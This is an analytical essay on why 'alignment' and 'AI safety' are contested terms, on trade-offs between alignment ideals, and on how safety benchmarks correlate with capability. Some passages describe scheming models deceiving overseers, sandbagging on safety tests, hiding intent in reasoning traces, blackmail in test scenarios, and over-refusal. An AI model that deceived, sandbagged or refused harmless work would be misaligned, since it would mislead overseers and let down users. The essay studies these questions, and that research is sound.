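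The remedies differ too. A glossary is enough for people who differ only over a word, while a factual dispute needs evidence. A dispute over values may need a compromise or a vote. People who agree on an action for different reasons may need nothing until circumstances change.

### What counts as hiding

A shared word hides a disagreement only if it leads someone to believe falsely that others agree, or keeps someone from noticing that there is a choice to make. This can happen without anyone intending it. Ambiguity alone isn't enough, since "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, but people rarely confuse the two.

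A shared word can create a false belief in agreement. Suppose two foundations announce that they will jointly fund alignment. One means research on machines smarter than people, the other means better chatbots, and each believes that the other has accepted its plan. A shared word can also leave a choice unnoticed, even when nobody has a false belief about who agrees. Suppose a legislator votes for an "AI safety" budget without realizing that the money could pay for either audits of hiring software or research on keeping control of very capable systems. She has left that decision to whoever drafts the spending plan.

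By this criterion, proving concealment requires evidence of what particular readers believed and whether they would have acted differently if someone had explained the word. A list of conflicting definitions is not enough. Dai and Christiano were therefore debating the right question when they disagreed over whether readers misunderstood the phrase "approach to alignment". The answer may vary with the audience, since a sentence that is clear to specialists can mislead a minister.

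### Chalmers's test

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2011) offers a way to find out which disagreements remain once people stop arguing over a word. He starts with an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

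Chalmers calls a dispute verbal, to a first approximation, when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His test, the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Bar the suspect word, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
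3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If they find none, it was probably verbal.

People who argue about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But if they are arguing about whether Pluto is a planet, they may have nothing left to dispute once they stop using the word "planet".

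The second step needs care, because people who disagree about one thing usually disagree about others. As a rough guide, Chalmers treats the new dispute as part of the old one if reasonable parties who agreed on either answer to the new question would then agree on the same answer to the old one. He excludes cases where the new question matters only because it settles what the word means. For example, a disagreement between two astronomers about whether tradition should decide how people use "planet" is still a dispute about the word.

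The test can also reveal false agreement. Chalmers notes that people may accept the same sentence only because they understand one of its terms differently. The two foundations both say that they fund alignment, but they mean different things by the word. They would discover the difference if they had to announce their plans without it.

Suppose an engineer counts reducing hallucinations (false statements that a language model makes up and presents as fact) as alignment research, and a theorist who worries about smarter-than-human machines does not. If they avoid the word "alignment", they can still agree that the work makes a chatbot more accurate and that customers want accurate answers. They may disagree about whether the same techniques would help stop a much more capable system from deceiving its operators.

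This is a factual question, but it is part of their original dispute only if the answer would change their positions in it. The theorist might accept the label if he became convinced that the techniques would carry over. The engineer might keep it either way, because she thinks giving customers true answers is enough. Her dispute with the theorist would then be partly verbal. Chalmers suggests numbering the senses in such cases. Alignment₁ could mean that a model does what its users want, including telling the truth, and alignment₂ could mean that a smarter-than-human system reliably pursues beneficial goals. Both can then agree that the engineer does alignment₁ research and discuss whether it will help with alignment₂.

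Someone who uses Christiano's definition would ask why the model gets things wrong. If it lacks the information, it may be trying to help and failing. If it has the information but makes something up because its training rewarded confident answers, the fault may lie in what it is trying to do. Researchers would have to examine the model to find out, since agreeing on a definition would not tell them which explanation is right.

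*Is bias a safety issue?* Suppose a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Two officials who discuss the case without the word "safety" may agree that the program harms these women, that its developer should correct it, and that an equality regulator has the skills to check. If they agree on everything else too, they differ only over the word. If one thinks that the people who test models for dangerous abilities should also test for bias, because the same methods work for both, and the other doubts this, they disagree about a fact. If they agree about the methods but can hire only one person, they may find that they disagree about which harm matters more.

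The name can still matter after the officials have resolved everything else. Suppose a law requires developers to correct "safety defects" before releasing a product. The law then requires a company to correct bias only if bias counts as a safety defect. Chalmers makes the same point about laws, contracts and words with strong connotations, such as "torture". A dispute about such a word can be verbal and still matter, so he reserves "merely verbal" for disputes in which nothing important depends on the word.

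The test has an exception that matters for definitions based on good outcomes. If people bar "good" and every other moral term, they may have no words left to state a moral disagreement, even though they still disagree. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English, but a disagreement about whether a future run by benevolent machines would be good may be one.

The test's result also applies only to the people who took it. Another engineer and another theorist might use "alignment" in the same sense and disagree only about the facts. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* therefore places a heavy burden of proof on anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal, since philosophers usually choose their words with care.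 Dai and Christiano were careful too, and they still disagreed about which problems were urgent after they had sorted out their two senses of "alignment".

### Essentially contested concepts

Some words may stay in dispute because of the kind of concept they express. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) argued that people endlessly dispute the proper use of "art", "democracy" and "a Christian life" with respectable arguments, and that these disputes need not come from confusion or conflicting interests.

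He illustrated this with an imaginary sport, something like skittles. The champions are whoever plays best, but the sport has no scores, judges or season. One team relies on speed when bowling, another on direction, and others on height or spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to convert the others to their idea of good play.

Gallie gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

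1. It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves.
4. Circumstances may change what counts as the achievement, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept and has some appreciation of their criteria.
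6. All parties derive their use from an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. Their competition plausibly sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

"Alignment" meets some of these criteria fairly well. Calling a model aligned is usually praise, although few people would value intent alignment with a dictator. People want several things from an aligned system, such as honesty, obedience and harmlessness, and they rank them differently. When language models arrived, many researchers changed what they counted as success, which few of them had predicted.

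Gallie's fifth condition, that users know others contest the word, holds for some users of "alignment" but not all. Christiano and Dai each knew that the other used the word differently, but an engineer who learned it from a product announcement may not know that anyone contests it. This limits how far people who defend the word can rely on Gallie's idea. Someone who knows that others contest a word is unlikely to assume that they all mean the same thing by it, so the people it misleads are mostly those who don't know. For them, "alignment" does not yet work as an essentially contested concept.

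The sixth condition, a shared exemplar, is the hardest to meet. Gallie added it, along with the seventh, to distinguish contested concepts from confused terms that cover two or more separate ideas. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats the exemplar as the key to the theory. Supporters of democracy can look back to a long tradition of revolts and reforms, including the French Revolution. Alignment researchers have no aligned superintelligence to look back to, and a theorist is unlikely to accept InstructGPT as the model for one. Gallie's exemplar can be a vague tradition, but it is an achievement that others try to revive. The long effort to stop machines from pursuing the wrong goals could count as a tradition, but it has mostly produced descriptions of a problem.

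"Alignment" therefore looks more like several related concepts with one name than a single contested concept. People can number the concepts, as Chalmers suggests, and then compare them. Many disputes that use the word also depend on predictions, such as whether human feedback will still work on systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Gallie contrasted contested concepts with scientific theories, which decisive results usually refute eventually. A decisive result could also refute a prediction about human feedback.

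Even when a concept meets the first six conditions, Gallie thought the contest over it might not be worth continuing if it ruined the players and their supporters or divided them into hostile political camps.

### The empty signifier

The political theorist Ernesto Laclau offered a harsher diagnosis. He developed the idea of the empty signifier to explain how groups with different demands can unite behind one term, and he devoted a chapter of *Emancipations* (1996) to why such terms matter to politics. He compared them to gold, which is one useful commodity among others but also represents value in general. In the same way, one group's particular demand may come to represent what everyone wants. According to Verso's *Against Populist Reason*, "empty" means that the term has no predetermined content, not that it has no meaning. Particular groups keep trying to supply the content and never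 fully succeed.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, applied the idea to language models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hardly anyone objects to AI that is "aligned with human values", but people share no definition of it.
2. To train a model, developers need data, so someone has to decide which behaviours matter and what the words for them mean.
3. Those decisions reflect the views of particular people, such as a company's staff and the raters it hires.
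4. If developers keep the general phrase and don't report the decisions, one group's values can pass for everyone's.
5. So developers should say what they chose and who made the choice.

Kirk and colleagues sort the decisions by whether developers ask for good answers in general or for particular traits, and by whether they define their terms or leave the definitions to the raters. The table gives an example of each combination.

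| | Developers define the terms | Raters interpret the terms |
|---|---|---|
| **General quality** | Raters choose the best summary, following a detailed account of what a good summary does | Raters judge how far an edit improved a response's "alignment with human values" |
| **Named traits** | Raters check for safety, which the developers define by objectives drawn from Google's AI principles | Raters judge which answers are helpful or harmless, as they see fit |

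Kirk and colleagues do not favor any of the four. A developer who wants to enforce one policy needs strict definitions, while a researcher who wants to learn how people differ should leave room for interpretation. Kirk and colleagues also warn that asking raters for their own views can look democratic when the raters are a few American contractors or a self-selected group of internet users.

The argument works well against slogans but less well against the word "alignment" itself, because Kirk and colleagues also list many definite things researchers have meant by it, including agreement with people's intentions, stated preferences and goals. A word with many definite meanings is ambiguous, but it becomes empty in Laclau's sense when someone uses it to gather support from people who mean different things by it and declines to choose one meaning.

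Since 2023, laboratories have made it harder to argue that calling a model "aligned" is an empty claim. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publish long documents that set out how their models should behave. If a company says its model is aligned and means that the model follows such a document, outsiders can read the rules and show the claim is false by finding cases where the model breaks them.

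But a written rule may contain undefined words. Kirk and colleagues found that Anthropic, in some of its early principles, asked a model to find everything "harmful, unethical, or socially biased" in an answer without defining those terms. Two companies may also publish different rules and both call their models aligned. And a specification of behaviour doesn't settle questions about motives, since a system could follow every rule while its developers watched and still have other aims. The charge of concealment now fits best when a company tells the public that a model is aligned with "human values" without mentioning that those values are the ones in its own document, because customers may then wrongly conclude that humanity was consulted.

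### In defence of leaving things vague

People can often work together without agreeing on first principles, and might achieve less if they insisted on agreement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument about judges in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observed that people in legal disputes try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation of it, and leave deeper principles aside. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He thought this keeps a society stable and lets people with different beliefs show each other respect.

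Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommended the same approach to researchers who seemed divided into those concerned with AI's near-term effects and those concerned with its long-term effects. They proposed that the two groups set aside a theoretical dispute when it looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, one group might want researchers to publish more cautiously because criminals could exploit their work now, and the other because of what far more advanced systems might do later. Both could support the same publication rules.

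Stix and Maas supported this with history. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a common set of policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Nanotechnologists, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003 and left people with a caricature of their field. A few chosen cases make the benefit of unity plausible, but they cannot show that it made the difference, since the superpowers had their own reasons to limit missile defences.

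Sunstein's judges, however, agree on a specific result while leaving their reasons vague. People who unite behind "safe AI" often share an abstraction but have yet to agree on what anyone should do. Stix and Maas warned that an agreement that stops at a principle such as "responsible AI development" discourages people from debating their differences and doesn't produce a policy.

Sunstein's later work offers a better defence of vague words. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) adds a kind of agreement in which people accept an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it covers. He considers such agreements crucial to making constitutions. A broad name might similarly help a young field by letting people found journals and institutes before they have settled what belongs in them. But a constitution usually comes with courts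 that decide what its phrases require in each case, and there is no such court to decide what counts as alignment.

Neither kind of agreement has to mislead anyone. The committee members who want to remove the hedge can tell each other their reasons, the sight lines and the bus stop, and still vote together. They can also expect to disagree if someone proposes a wall where the hedge stood.

The defence fails when resources are scarce and the agreement doesn't say how to divide them. Suppose two groups campaign together for an AI safety institute with a budget of £10 million, and each expects £7 million for its own concerns. Their expectations add up to £14 million, so at least one group is mistaken about what it is campaigning for. If they had agreed on equal shares beforehand, they could have avoided the mistake and kept their different reasons for wanting the institute.

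It also fails when one group's measure damages another's aim. People who study discrimination may want companies to release their models so that outsiders can inspect them, while people who fear biological weapons may want companies to withhold the same models. Both could support a law that tells a regulator to "make AI safe". Whichever option the regulator then chose, one group would have helped to create a power that was used against its own aim. Similarly, training a model to meet one conception of alignment may make it harder for that model to meet a rival conception.

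Stix and Maas themselves regarded such agreements as stopgaps. An agreement may break down when the technology changes, and people who settle on a policy too early may never have the conversation that would have led them all to prefer another. Before relying on a shared word, the members of a coalition could separately write down how they would spend the first million pounds and which of their allies' proposals they would oppose. If their answers are compatible, they can postpone the argument about principles.

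## Disagreements about technical methods

People who agree that they work on alignment may still want developers to do opposite things to the same model. Jha and colleagues argue that this happens because "AI alignment" covers several ideals, and realistic work towards one can set back another. If they are right, defining the terms more clearly would help people see the conflict but would not resolve it.

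### Three alignment ideals

Jha and colleagues describe three common ideals, which differ in what people want to align and what they want to align it to.

Under the ideal of *Task Reliability*, an AI is aligned if it does what people want. Any output short of the most competent one possible counts as misalignment, so a language model that invents a court case is misaligned, and so is an image model that describes a dog as a cat. Aligning a system is therefore almost the same as making it better at its tasks. Jha and colleagues place InstructGPT under this ideal because Ouyang and colleagues judged it by whether its visible behaviour matched what people wanted.

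*Social Judiciousness* concerns AI systems in the settings where people use them, and counts a system as misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. A video recommender that maximises clicks may do exactly what its designers intended and still be misaligned, because it makes viewers addicted or divides them politically. Judging it requires looking at the company that runs it and the people who watch, as well as the software. Jha and colleagues name two sources of such failures: biased, unrepresentative or unreliable training data, and powerful or malicious people who use AI for their own ends.

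*Takeover Avoidance* concerns highly advanced future systems. Under this definition, an AI is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The worry is that such a system might pursue a goal its developers never specified, and hide this until humans could no longer interfere. The definition is broader than its name suggests, since it would also cover a simple program that optimises for selling worthless insurance.

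The table combines the two in which Jha and colleagues compare the ideals.

| Ideal | What is to be aligned | Aligned to what | Source of harm | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | AI behaviour that developers can measure locally | The developers' intentions | None assumed | Positive |
| Social Judiciousness | AI systems deployed in realistic settings | Some external moral or social standard | Incompetence or misdirected competence | Negative |
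| Takeover Avoidance | What very advanced AI systems optimise for | Targets that do not involve a takeover | Misdirected competence | Negative |

Jha and colleagues say that their list is incomplete, and Christiano's intent alignment shows why. Intent alignment concerns a system's motives, which Task Reliability ignores, but it applies to any system that can try to do something, even one that is far from being able to take over the world.

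### The hallucination example

The table's fourth column separates harms from incompetence, which happen because a system does a task badly, from harms from misdirected competence, which happen because it does something well that people did not want. Policing software that learns biased associations from old arrest records is an example of incompetence. A system that skilfully deceives its overseers is an example of misdirected competence. Jha and colleagues use the distinction to argue that a single improvement can reduce one kind of harm and increase the other. Their main example runs roughly as follows:

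1. Language models sometimes hallucinate, and people who believe the false statements spread misinformation.
2. This is a harm from incompetence, so researchers who care about Social Judiciousness have reason to reduce hallucinations.
3. A model that hallucinates less is more competent, and may also understand its own situation better.
4. A model with hidden aims could use that understanding to deceive its overseers, or to recognise a safety test and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging.
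5. So people who care about Takeover Avoidance may object to reducing hallucinations unless developers also take specific countermeasures.

Jha and colleagues argue for this trade-off but do not measure it. The third step depends on how developers reduce hallucinations. They could train a larger model that learns more facts, let the model look facts up, or train it to say "I don't know" when, for example, someone asks about an obscure treaty. This last method teaches the model no new facts, though it may teach it something about the limits of its own knowledge. That could help a scheming model a little, but probably much less than a general gain in ability would.

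The fourth step assumes that the model already has hidden aims, and reducing hallucinations would not give it any. Greater accuracy may also help overseers. If a laboratory uses one model to check another's work, a checker that invents fewer facts should raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer real problems. Reducing hallucinations could therefore raise or lower the overall risk of takeover.

Based on this example, Jha and colleagues ask how often interventions that reduce hallucinations also increase the abilities a model would need for scheming. They also ask whether models with more situational awareness are better at sandbagging. To test the first question directly, researchers could reduce hallucinations in one of two copies of a model, then compare the copies on tests of deception.

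Comparisons between models provide indirect evidence. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a preprint by independent researchers, scored models on two knowledge tests and on fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Among 21 models, those that knew more tended to behave worse, with a rank correlation of −0.44. (A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated.) When Wang and colleagues enlarged the group to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, but the difference was too uncertain to show that the relationship had changed.

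*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to misbehave in areas such as cybersecurity, reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. This weak correlation gives little support to the idea that more capable models are safer by default, but it doesn't establish the opposite. Comparisons between different companies' models also can't show what would happen to one model if its developer reduced its hallucinations.

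Jha and colleagues' other example is about sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. A developer who wants a chatbot to stop encouraging people's pseudoscientific theories might give it better access to facts, which could also increase its situational awareness. People worried about a gradual loss of human influence might like a chatbot that doesn't trap users in their own beliefs but dislike giving companies the power to overrule those beliefs. If developers avoided that problem by making the chatbot less judgmental, it might encourage the theories again.

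### Doing what people want and avoiding what they don't

The last column of the table separates positive alignment, which specifies properties people want a system to have, from negative alignment, which specifies properties they want it to lack. In logic, the two can be equivalent. "The system does only what we want" means the same as "the system does nothing we don't want":

for every action a: (does a → we want a) is equivalent to (we don't want a → does not do a)

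A model may improve at mathematics, which is progress in positive alignment, while inventing more facts, which is a setback in negative alignment. This happens in practice because people check different things. A developer can easily test whether a model solves a set of mathematics problems, but can't list every way in which it might misbehave. Jha and colleagues point to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than the company's earlier GPT-4.5 on a test called PersonQA.

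The three ideals conflict less in this example than they may seem to. Jha and colleagues include reducing hallucinations among the goals of Task Reliability, so a model that improves at mathematics but becomes less accurate has mixed results under that ideal alone.

A better example from Jha and colleagues concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers can train models to write nothing objectionable there, which improves the visible text. But Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI research from 2025 to warn that this training may leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model "to hide its intent". The developer would then have succeeded by the standard of Task Reliability, because the behaviour it can measure is what it wanted, but it would also have made an important warning sign less reliable for anyone trying to avoid a takeover.

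There is also evidence that refusing harmful requests conflicts with being useful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compares 53 models on benchmarks that include tests of refusal and of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, and the relationship was strong. Someone who wants fewer social harms and someone who wants a reliable assistant may therefore disagree about which of two models is better aligned. The result covers only existing models, and better training might improve both scores.

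### Whether trade-offs rule out a single aim

Jha and colleagues call it "simply implausible" that a broader ideal unites all three. They think some alignment ideals are not just different, as red and square are, but incompatible, like being red all over and green all over. If an intervention advances one ideal and sets back another, they argue, no single ideal can unify the two.

The conclusion doesn't follow from a trade-off alone. A blood-thinning drug lowers a patient's risk of stroke but raises the risk of bleeding. Two doctors may disagree about who should take it, but both want to keep patients healthy, which includes preventing both strokes and bleeds. Someone could similarly define alignment as making AI's effects good overall, count both misinformation and takeover as bad effects, and weigh them against each other when reducing one raises the risk of the other.

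The comparison with colours is also misleading, because an AI can be accurate and have no interest in power. The hallucination example shows at most that some ways of making a system accurate would make it more dangerous if it were interested in power.

A stronger example for Jha and colleagues would be a government that builds a chatbot to spread lies about its opponents. The chatbot could meet the standard of Task Reliability only by obeying and that of Social Judiciousness only by refusing, so it could not meet both. Even this example doesn't rule out a broader ideal, such as one that requires the chatbot to obey its developers unless their orders would seriously harm other people.

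A weaker version of the argument succeeds. Clinical trials count strokes and bleeds in the same patients, and doctors can compare the two by how many people each kills or disables. Researchers have no comparable way to weigh a measured fall in misinformation against a guess that the chance of an AI takeover has risen slightly. Two people could therefore accept the unifying ideal and still disagree about almost every project. This supports Jha and colleagues' claim that the ideals produce competing technical priorities, but it doesn't show that the people who hold them lack a common purpose.

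### Two objections and the replies

Jha and colleagues argue that these disputes involve disagreement about facts, not only about values. They reason that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another ideal must think a takeover is implausible.

This is too hasty, because researchers can prioritize other problems without considering a takeover impossible. One might put the chance of a takeover at 1% and still work on discrimination, because she thinks people who are being wronged now have a stronger claim on her help. Another might accept the same 1% but doubt that present research could reduce it. The first disagreement is about values and the second is about facts. Jha and colleagues are still right that the disputes are not purely about values. Even if people agreed on their values and stopped using the word "alignment", as Chalmers's test requires, it would remain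 an open question whether fewer hallucinations would help a scheming model.

A more modest objection is that the ideals differ in principle but rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues find this more plausible and give examples that support it. Filtering harmful material out of training data may reduce both social harms and the risk of takeover without making a model much less useful. Tests by outside organisations may also serve several ideals.

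They answer that even such tests vary widely. An official who doesn't know the difference may order a test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the main worry is demographic bias, or the reverse. But this conflict is over attention and money, since testing for self-replication doesn't make a model more biased. Reducing hallucinations, however, might make a scheming model more dangerous, if the argument is correct.

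Jha and colleagues also say that anyone who claims the ideals are broadly complementary needs to argue for it, and that they have found no such argument in print. Their own view needs an argument just as much, and a few plausible conflicts show only that the ideals sometimes compete, not how often. They acknowledge that their case is conceptual, and reply that researchers have to know what the disagreements are before they can measure them. They add that studies of who cites whom can't show whether two groups' aims conflict. This is a good reason to do the conceptual work first, but how often the trade-offs occur and how large they are remain empirical questions.

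### Sorting research by its effects

Many researchers try to avoid these problems by dividing technical work into alignment research, which makes AI systems more aligned, and capabilities research, which makes them more capable. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, considers this distinction confused. He thinks "aligned" and "capable" usefully describe AI systems, but gives three reasons why people can't reliably sort research by whether it improves alignment or capabilities.

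The effects of research are hard to predict. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin studied barnacles and finches and found principles that apply to all life. Ngo expects major discoveries about neural networks to be useful in equally varied ways. Methods for catching a model's mistakes can also produce better training data. Interpretability may let researchers inspect a model's reasoning and improve its performance. MIRI kept some of its theoretical work secret because it thought the results might help others build more capable AI.

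Even if researchers could predict the effects of their work, they would disagree about which effects are good, because they have different threat models. Ngo observes that people who think alignment is very difficult are more likely to see most existing research as useless or harmful. He gives Yudkowsky as an example and contrasts him with Christiano, who has defended research on RLHF and on agents built from language models.

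Ngo's remaining reason is that, for people concerned about artificial general intelligence, most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. He calls it applications research, which improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to have much effect elsewhere. For instance, training a model to find cracks in railway tracks doesn't bring general intelligence closer or show anyone how to control it. Ngo therefore considers some published comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading.

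These reasons are strongest against sorting individual projects, and people may still be able to compare approaches. A commenter on Ngo's essay agreed that much research inevitably serves both alignment and capabilities. But the commenter argued that methods that work only if people can tolerate failures and fix them afterwards are often good enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be good enough for alignment. The commenter also suggested that people assembling a dangerous machine should add the parts that make it dangerous last. By that standard, the order of discoveries matters even if every discovery has both uses. Ngo proposes defining alignment research by its approach instead of its effects.

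### The case of human feedback

Ngo lists RLHF first among examples of alignment work that has advanced capabilities. He writes that it makes language models "more obedient" but also better at carrying out tasks coherently.

A model trained only to predict text might respond to a request to summarise a letter by continuing the letter, even if a better-phrased request would have produced a decent summary. After training with human feedback, it writes the summary when asked. People may agree about everything the model does but disagree about whether this training made it more capable, because they define capability differently. The training mostly improved the model's alignment if capability means what an expert can get from it at best, but it also made the model more capable if capability means what an ordinary customer can get from it.

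Raters may also reward ability directly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe the argument that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to satisfy their preferences trains it to be smarter. They consider this and similar intuitive arguments unreliable without measurements. Still, a rater who prefers a correct proof to a faulty one rewards mathematical skill along with the model's apparent willingness to help.

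The different threat models lead to opposite judgements of the same technique. Ouyang and colleagues expected RLHF to help with superhuman systems. Someone who expects it to fail on such systems could reply that it makes present models more profitable, attracts investment, and so leaves less time to find a method that works. Deciding between these views requires knowing whether the technique keeps working as models improve and how much it has accelerated their development, and InstructGPT's success with customers can't settle either question.

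Much work with human feedback also fits Ngo's category of applications research. For example, a bank that uses customer ratings to make a chatbot more polite applies an alignment technique without contributing much to alignment or to general capability.

InstructGPT also gets mixed results when judged by the three ideals. It was clearly a success for Task Reliability. Its more truthful answers count towards Social Judiciousness, but it learned the preferences of only a small group. The experiment did not test the important question for Takeover Avoidance, which is whether human approval remains a good guide when a system can produce work that its raters don't understand.

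### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

Ren and colleagues tried to replace such arguments with measurements by testing whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. Their main results cover 26 chat models available by mid-2024, including versions of Llama 3 and Mixtral, so the exact figures come from models that are now far behind the best.

They first ran the models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the single scale along which the models' scores vary most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capabilities score. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings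 agreed:

capabilities correlation = rank correlation (capabilities score, safety score)

A high figure means more capable models tend to get better safety scores, and a negative figure means they tend to get worse scores. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
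|---|---|---|
| Quality of conversation, judged by a language model | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Which of two anonymous models users prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Understanding long passages, for research on scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% |
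| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary, Ren and colleagues say that around half of the benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. They warn that this permits "safetywashing", presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. Companies might do this to improve their image and researchers to win grants, and work by a well-known safety team might count as safety research merely because of who did it. Ren and colleagues think vague ideas of "AI safety" make all this easier, whether or not anyone intends it.

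Their example of two measures of calibration shows how the choice of a measure can hide the problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds together two things:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but the first has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the second has 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Lower is better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the measure in the table, which leaves out the second term.

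A model that knows more facts does not necessarily judge its own knowledge better, which matters for the argument about hallucinations. Developers may be able to train a model to improve that judgement without making it much more capable, which would reduce the trade-off that Jha and colleagues fear. The correlations do not show that such training would work, but they make it worth testing.

Based on their results, Ren and colleagues propose that "AI safety" in machine-learning research should mean a set of clearly stated goals that measurements can separate from general progress in capability. They argue that safety researchers should not work on problems that larger models will solve anyway. This is sensible advice about priorities but a strange definition. If better general ability stopped models from giving dangerous medical advice, the advice would still have been a safety problem, even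 if no specialist needed to work on it. What counts as safety research would also change whenever the correlations between safety measurements and general capability changed. Ren and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe safety properties as a set of aims that changes over time.

The correlations are also weaker evidence about particular techniques than about benchmarks. Suppose five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a safety test, in the same order as their capability, and a new training method adds 20 points to each. The correlation with capability is 100% before and after, even though every model is now safer by that test. High correlations on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena therefore don't show that human feedback merely increases capability, though they do mean that a company can't prove it has made progress on safety by pointing out that its new, larger model scores higher.

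Researchers can avoid this mistake by testing a method on one fixed model. Ren and colleagues reply that such conventions are weak, because others ignore them once a benchmark becomes popular. They say Google DeepMind reported results on BBQ Disambiguated as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had presented it as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. Scores on BBQ Disambiguated had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

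One reader of the online summary also objected that a company can advertise a higher score only if the score rises noticeably, and a correlation doesn't measure how much it rises. Ren and colleagues do consider the slope, or how steeply scores increase with capability, but the reader complained that they didn't explain this when describing their method. TruthfulQA had seemed less correlated with capability among weaker models, and Ren and colleagues caution that sycophancy might change in the same way.

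### Later studies of benchmarks

More recent studies suggest that different safety benchmarks also give inconsistent results. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data and found very low correlations between many of the benchmarks it selected. The exceptions were three that all tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

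Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement among tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The same 18 models ranked differently on three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can do well on it partly through incompetence. R-Judge's main score is also flawed, because a program that called every record unsafe would have scored 0.690, ahead of five of the 21 models tested.

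Their work also shows how easily a small sample can suggest a trade-off that a larger one doesn't support. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm did worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

In the broadest of these studies, Desai and colleagues began with 39 safety and 17 capability benchmarks and discarded eight that gave unreliable or uninformative rankings. They grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure. Capability benchmarks in the same group usually ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. For tests of bias, refusal and the ability to detect unsafe content, the correlations within a group were frequently close to zero or negative. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

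Desai and colleagues partly confirm the earlier worry about capability. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other benchmarks in the same category, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for new models, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it has absorbed a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

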